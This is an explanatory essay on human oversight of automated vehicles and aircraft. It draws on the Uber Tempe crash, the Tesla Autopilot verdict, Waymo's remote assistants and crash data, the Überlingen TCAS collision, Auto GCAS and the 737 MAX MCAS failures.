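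To take over quickly, a driver must also realise that they need to. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this in a 2018 study with 76 drivers on a track. The car drove itself very reliably for about half an hour while reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then a car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them beforehand. Many of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with it.

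### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

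The Tempe crash fits the part about blame. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the operator, though Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator. The crash fits the part about limited control less well. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it if she had been watching, and she broke a rule she knew about. But she could not control how little warning the car gave her. A prosecutor could reasonably hold her responsible, but that doesn't explain why nobody else faced criminal charges for a design that depended on an operator's constant attention.

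In August 2025 a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which it found 33% responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

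According to WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence side, one of the two main questions at the trial was whether Autopilot was defective because it let drivers switch it on in unsafe conditions and monitored their attention poorly. The other was whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that the system could do more than it safely could.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. After the verdict it added that he had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes blaming the driver as the company's usual strategy, and says it worked in an earlier trial over a driver who had been drinking. But Benavides Leon was a bystander, so Tesla could not blame the victim for the crash.

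An operator who wants to share the blame also needs evidence, which the manufacturer may hold. Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that the judge sanctioned the company for withholding crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since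 punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct, which can be bad even if the driver's was worse. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

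If the verdict stands, the crumple zone will have failed to protect the manufacturer, though the jury still attributed two-thirds of the fault to the driver. The type of proceeding probably explains much of the contrast with Tempe. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, while the Arizona criminal court had one defendant and could rule only on her case. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no jury assigned the company a share.

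### Can better monitoring fix it?

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight. The NTSB did not measure their effect, which would have been hard to isolate because Uber had also improved the software and was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

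The best evidence for cameras comes from ordinary trucking. In 2011, Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski reported on two companies that recorded risky events on video and had managers coach the drivers afterwards. The rate of such events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. Those drivers were steering their own trucks, though, so the study does not show that cameras keep people alert when a machine is driving. Victor's experiment also gives reason for doubt, because a camera would have rated many of the drivers who crashed as attentive.

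In Tempe, a camera could still have made a large difference if someone had acted on what it showed. A chime during the last glance might have come only about three seconds before impact, which is barely enough time. But a supervisor who received a report of the 26.5-second glance, more than 23 minutes earlier, could have called Vasquez and told her to stop the car.

A second operator helps if that person is watching. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs in a simplified flight simulator were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had failed to report. Uber's second operators may have done better because their job differed from the driver's, and because a driver would be less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

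Good laboratory evidence supports shorter shifts. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. Uber's new limit of two hours between breaks is four times that long. But a break would not have saved Herzberg, because Vasquez had been on duty for about 45 minutes and the software had been driving without interruption for only the last 19.

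## Waymo's driverless taxis and their remote assistants

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by February 2026 it had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities and was selling over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo employs remote assistants in distant offices, whereas Uber put a backup driver inside its Tempe test car. The assistants watch no particular car and help only when a car sends a request.

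### What the car asks and who answers

The public knew little about remote assistants until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven self-driving companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Most of the replies describe remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the truck company Aurora's assistants to dispatchers, who can advise a driver about a road closure but can't steer. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

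Waymo's letter, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes a similar arrangement. When the car's software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to an available agent with the right certification, who answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and working on the problem, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent replies. It can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one video Waymo published, the car held back from an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

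An assistant is therefore in the loop only when the car waits for an answer. Nobody is on the loop, because nobody is watching the car. In an emergency the human is out of the loop, and McNamara writes that requests for assistance are not meant to help avoid collisions.

About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. Half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff deal with collisions, police and towing. A signal between a car and an office typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way if the office is in America and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad.

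*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the overseas offices because of this longer delay and because their staff hold Philippine driving licences. The complaint about delay is weaker, since an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a person needs several seconds to read a scene and reply. It would matter a great deal if the person were steering, and Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The complaint about licences is stronger because some of the questions the agents answer depend on American traffic law, although Waymo says it trains them in local rules.

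Remote staff can move a vehicle themselves in only a few cases. If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep off the road at 2 mph, but Waymo said its agents had never done this outside training. Tesla lets its remote operators take control and drive at up to 10 mph. Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox told Markey that their staff can't drive the vehicles at all.

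None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo called the raw number immaterial and said that requests per mile were falling. The rate can't be worked out from its staffing figures. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 an hour. The fleet drives a total of about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so the agents could handle about one request every three miles, but the actual rate could be far lower. The chief executive of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4% of the time.

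This arrangement avoids the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. But the assistant starts with no knowledge of the scene and can only correct errors that the software flags as doubtful. Suppose a car requests help with 30% of the errors it is about to make, and assistants correct 90% of those. The catch rate *d* is then 27%, and even perfect assistants could raise it only to 30%.

### The insurance institute's study

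In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the most careful outside comparison with human drivers, a preprint titled *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to decide which crashes to count. Federal rules made companies report almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

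The researchers took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver on board.

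Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 75%.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
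|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is an apparent exception, based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result either. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

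The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before that step. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, though the human figure leaves out incidents that drivers didn't report. Counting only the 25 rated a definite "yes" would give 0.5. The researchers' choice to include every "maybe" was probably cautious, since police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes but only 42% of the "maybes", according to the federal data.

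Other objections concern the comparison with human drivers. Average human driving includes people who are drunk, texting or racing, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, so the study doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's cars also seem to have spent more of their time on slow streets, since nearly half of their crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo kept mostly to the city. Although Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, 31 of its 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure.

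These objections could account for part of the threefold gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and the researchers thought a Waymo might have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is slightly more than the human rate would predict but too few to support a firm conclusion.

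A bigger gap in the study is that it can't show whether a person makes the machine safer. Every driverless Waymo had remote assistants available, so the 68% reflects the car and its assistants together. Another 25 police-reportable crashes involved Waymo's automation under supervision, but Waymo doesn't publish the mileage for supervised driving, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a person in the driver's seat made the same software safer.

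IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Researchers can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies, unlike Waymo, don't volunteer their driverless mileage.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo's own figures are more favorable and cover more miles. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million miles. In June 2026 the company was claiming a thirteenfold reduction over more than 170 million miles, according to Libertatea's *Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*. Its figures to June 2026 cover 271 million miles. There is less doubt about whether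 people would have reported serious crashes, but Waymo's staff choose the human benchmark, and the objections about empty cars and average drivers still apply.

Even 271 million miles is a short distance for measuring deaths. Human drivers cause a little over one death per hundred million miles, so they would cause, on average, about three over that distance and about half a death over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. With such small numbers, luck can easily hide a large difference. Over 271 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of causing one death or none, and a fleet half as deadly would have about the same chance of causing three or more.

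Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers give a second estimate. Drivers in the four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, which would mean about six involvements in 271 million miles. This estimate is higher than the first partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. Involvement also doesn't imply blame. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man.

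If Waymo's true death rate were half the human rate, distinguishing the difference from chance would require well over a billion miles of driving. At the four million miles a week that the company reported in February 2026, Waymo would need about five more years to reach that total. A fast-growing fleet would reach it sooner, but its software would also keep changing, so the early miles would become less and less useful for judging the cars then on the road.

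### A wrong answer at a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, which requires traffic to stop under Texas law. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers, the usual baseline for comparison, drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

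In this case the remote assistant caused the error, or at least removed the last thing preventing it. The car had correctly stopped, and the assistant's answer led it to go. In the veto calculation, this was a wrong override (*f*), which people tend to forget when they call for human oversight.

Markey's staff argue that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. They are right. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its software couldn't settle. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car moves off next to a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus leaves. Either would take some time, but the decision would no longer depend on one person's glance.

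The senator's staff also wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. Both are unlikely explanations, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus was stopped with its stop arms out. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no.

The agent's mistake doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because the cars were then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Nobody has published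 how many involved a remote assistant.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a query covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a small blog. Both claims could be true if the incidents after the fix were concentrated in the winter.

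Waymo's main defence is that human drivers are worse. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. But human drivers there covered about 9.4 billion miles on ordinary roads in 2024, so that is roughly one violation per million miles. To match that rate with 23 violations, Waymo would have had to drive more than 20 million miles in Austin in about five months, perhaps a third of its national total. The school district covers only part of the urban area, so the true human rate is higher and this comparison is too rough to settle the matter. However, it does not support the claim that Waymo was doing better than people around school buses.

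### Errors that no assistant could stop

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph, and estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate is for a driver also starting at 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard outside the school might already have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

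The remote assistant could not have prevented this. The signal would have taken about 0.3 seconds to go to Michigan and back, and a quick human reaction might take another second. At 17 mph the car would have travelled about 10 metres in that time. According to the NTSB, the agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

A different weakness appeared on freeways, where Waymo had started carrying passengers in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove into a closed construction zone in the Phoenix area, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* repeats the account of one rider, who said that his car sped up with police in the distance. He remembered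 telling his fiancée, "We're dead," and said Waymo offered him three free rides.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Software that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no basis for requesting advice about it, so remote assistance is a poor safeguard against this sort of error, however good the assistants are.

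People caught the problem at the level of the fleet rather than the individual car. After the April incidents, a safety committee at Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, but this proved too narrow when cars in the Bay Area made similar mistakes a month later. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that the company took all its cars off freeways on 19 May and recalled 3,871 of them in June. A month before that recall, it had recalled about 3,800 after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Committees like this can prevent many later errors, provided the first few are not disastrous.

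Waiting for a human check sometimes holds up the cars. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) recounts how Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other traffic when a large power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops, and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and delayed the replies.

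A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. If 500 cars stop together at junctions where the traffic lights are out, and each answer takes 15 seconds, the last car waits nearly two minutes even if all 70 assistants on duty worldwide do nothing else. It may then need to ask again at the next junction. This was a common-cause failure, and the assistants probably made the streets more congested, even if every answer they gave was right.

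### Is full autonomy a myth?

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on undersea robots, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is a myth. He studied deep-sea vehicles, spacecraft, military drones and airliners, and found that automation had more often changed where and when people did their work than removed them. Some moved from the cockpit to a control room, while others, such as programmers, influenced the machine years before it acted. Mindell was sceptical of Google's plan to remove the driver entirely, and thought that the most useful machines would be ones that worked closely with people.

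Taken literally, his claim fits Waymo well. The company's taxis have no drivers, but it has remote assistants, a team that handles collisions, and committees that decide which roads the cars may use. A single word from an assistant in Michigan sent a car past a school bus. But the claim is so broad that it is nearly impossible to refute. People designed every machine, so by this standard no machine could be autonomous, and the word would no longer be useful.

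Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats automation as a matter of degree. In his view, human involvement in today's systems doesn't show that future systems will need it, and observers should track how much human work remains.

Waymo's letter gives enough information for a rough estimate of the assistants' time per trip. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet completes 400,000 paid trips and drives four million miles. Each trip therefore takes an average of less than two minutes of an assistant's time and covers ten miles, including the miles the car drives empty. A human taxi driver averaging 20 mph would need half an hour to drive that far. Adding the mechanics, cleaners and engineers would raise the total, but ordinary taxis need mechanics too. Hanson's argument about labour is therefore stronger, at least for the work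 of driving.

However, the amount of human work is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Remote assistants worked only two minutes a trip, yet one wrong answer mattered in Austin, and at that level of staffing they couldn't give enough help during the San Francisco power outage. The companies reply that a car that gets no answer can always pull over safely. That may be true of one car on a quiet street, but it is a bad plan for hundreds of taxis in a city where ambulances need to get through.

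Hanson's and Mindell's views predict different trends in requests per mile, a figure the companies won't disclose. If Hanson is right, the rate should keep falling towards zero as the software improves, but if Mindell is right, it should level off because new cities and new kinds of trouble keep producing situations that need a person. Waymo says the rate has fallen materially, but until it publishes the numbers, nobody outside the company can check whether the rate is still falling or levelling off.

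## Whether the pilot or the computer has the last word in aircraft

A driverless taxi in trouble can get advice only from a remote assistant, while an airliner has pilots on board, usually two, with a full set of controls. It also has computers that monitor other aircraft, rising ground and the risk of a stall. If pilot and computer conflict seconds before a crash, there is no time to discuss it, so designers and regulators have to decide beforehand which one prevails, and they have decided differently for different systems.

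### TCAS and the collision over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It needs no equipment on the ground. A unit on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their distance, bearing and altitude, and recalculates every second the time until the closest approach.

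*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators (BFU), gives the TCAS alert thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. TCAS issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, prompting the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate by radio, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

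In the 2002 design, the computer did the sensing and analysis and chose the manoeuvre, which the pilots then flew by hand, so their role was close to that of an actuator.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, and a late arrival at another airport, from two screens. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The controller didn't know that maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe did get an alarm and tried eleven times to phone him, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system and the backup had a fault.

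The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew pushed the nose down, TCAS issued a climb advisory to them and a descend advisory to the Boeing. "It says climb," said the Tupolev's copilot. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS advisory, so both aircraft descended together. The controller repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard, but the controller missed the report because another aircraft was calling on a second frequency.

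The collision would have been avoided if both crews had followed the same authority, whether the controller or TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The altitudes support this, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact and would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one climbing and the other descending at the required 1,500 feet per minute, they would have gained about 50 feet of separation every second.

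TCAS could reverse its advisories when a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the two aircraft had swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet. The designers had added this condition because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. These two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate, within 100 feet of each other, so the condition was not met. Later software handles this case better.

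The captain had some reason to think he was right. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" and did not cover conflicts between TCAS and a controller. The Tupolev's manual gave controllers' instructions priority in avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. In October 2002 BFU asked ICAO to give TCAS priority. ICAO has since required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way.

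The BFU reasoned that a pilot has no better information than TCAS in those last seconds. The controller had worse information, since his radar screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until about 20 seconds before the collision.

Crews do not always follow the rule, even when it is clear. Squawk7777 (2013), a contributor to a pilots' forum, reposted a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. An air traffic controller's clearance had brought two aircraft close together. One crew at first followed its TCAS advisories, then went back to following the controller, and the aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Airbus now offers an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, which removes one chance for the crew to disobey.

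### A fighter that takes over at the last instant

Fighter pilots sometimes faint because hard turns drain blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot act on an advisory. For this reason, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s in 2014 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can steer the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. If it predicts one, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that the pilot can override the system, and can take back manual control once the aircraft is safe.

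The system is designed to wait until the last instant before taking control. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground as part of the job and would soon switch off a computer that kept taking over. Air Combat Command's design rules therefore include a requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Waiting also reduces unnecessary interventions, since a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have started by then.

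An undated Lockheed Martin page credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained it as the aircraft was recovering. This is the highest of three counts the developers have published. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises the count to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of the ground collisions that cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The developers have an interest in a high count, but saves are fairly easy to verify because the flight data show the computer pulling up an aircraft that was seconds from the ground.

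The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy is about to add it to two more types of aircraft. Airliners can't simply copy it, because their structures are certified for about 2.5 g. An automatic escape maneuver would have to begin earlier, when it is less certain that the crew has missed the danger.

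### The 737 MAX and a single faulty sensor

Airbus has long designed its flight computers to block pilot commands that would stall or overstress an aircraft. Boeing traditionally let a determined pilot exceed such limits, but departed from that approach with the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles they generate extra lift, which makes it too easy for a pilot to raise the nose further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual.

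The aircraft has two vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. An early design also required a high g-force before MCAS would act, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which took the stabiliser just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column. If the vane still indicated a steep angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again.

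Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots were the backup, as the human operator was in Uber's test car, but they did not know what system they were expected to correct.

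On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then gave the controls to the first officer, who corrected less. About a minute later, some eleven minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

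Boeing then told airlines that pilots should respond by cutting electric power to the stabiliser with two switches. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabiliser by hand. The flight data suggest that they restored the power to use the motor. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board. Less than four minutes had passed since the first activation.

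Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the investigators had written too little in their final report about the crew's handling of speed and thrust. Both points can be true. Reducing thrust would have given the crew a better chance, but a manufacturer still should not build a system that only an unusually good crew can survive when one vane breaks.

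Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

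When the sensors disagree, the new MCAS leaves control to the crew. That is sensible for this system, but handing over control can also go wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, stalled an aircraft with no other serious fault. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

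### Time, sensors and the cost of a wrong move

| System | Time left when it acts | What it relies on | Cost of acting wrongly | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS at cruising altitude | About 35 seconds | Transponder replies, coordinated between aircraft | A short, unnecessary climb or descent | TCAS over the controller; the pilot can refuse if obeying is dangerous |
| Auto GCAS | The last instant | Position, aircraft performance and a terrain map | A sudden 5 g climb | The computer, unless the pilot overrides it |
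| Original MCAS | Usually no emergency | One vane | Repeated dives, possibly near the ground | The computer, until the pilots cut the power |
| Redesigned MCAS | Usually no emergency | Two vanes, compared | One limited push | The pilot |

The relative harm of a wrong action and a missed one matters as well as the time available. MCAS acted within seconds but did not need to, because its purpose was to improve how the aircraft handled in a rare part of its range. On an ordinary flight, an MCAS that failed to activate would have done little harm, but one that activated wrongly could kill everyone on board. With Auto GCAS, failing to act is the worse error, because it destroys the aircraft and probably kills the pilot, while a needless pull-up is usually just a fright. In terms of the veto condition, Boeing gave the computer an advantage over the pilot in a case where a wrong action was far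 more harmful than a missed one.

The harm a wrong action can do also changes during a flight. Near the ground, an instruction to descend could cause a crash, so TCAS does not issue resolution advisories (instructions to climb or descend) at low altitude. In January 2025 an airliner approaching Washington collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier, but TCAS gave them no instruction to climb.

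Extra sensors alone don't ensure that a flight computer gets reliable data. An Airbus A330 has three units that supply the angle of the oncoming air. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, one of them sent brief false spikes, and the software for rejecting spikes failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart. The flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The collision-avoidance system TCAS has a different limitation: it can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. Because of this, neither crew received a warning before a business jet and a Brazilian airliner collided over the Amazon in 2006, killing all 154 people on the airliner.

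### One pilot or two

If computers handle more of the flying, airlines may need fewer people to supervise them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a study of this question. EASA says that the project was one of six research actions with a joint budget of €14.2 million, and that the reasons for it included technical progress and the needs of industry.

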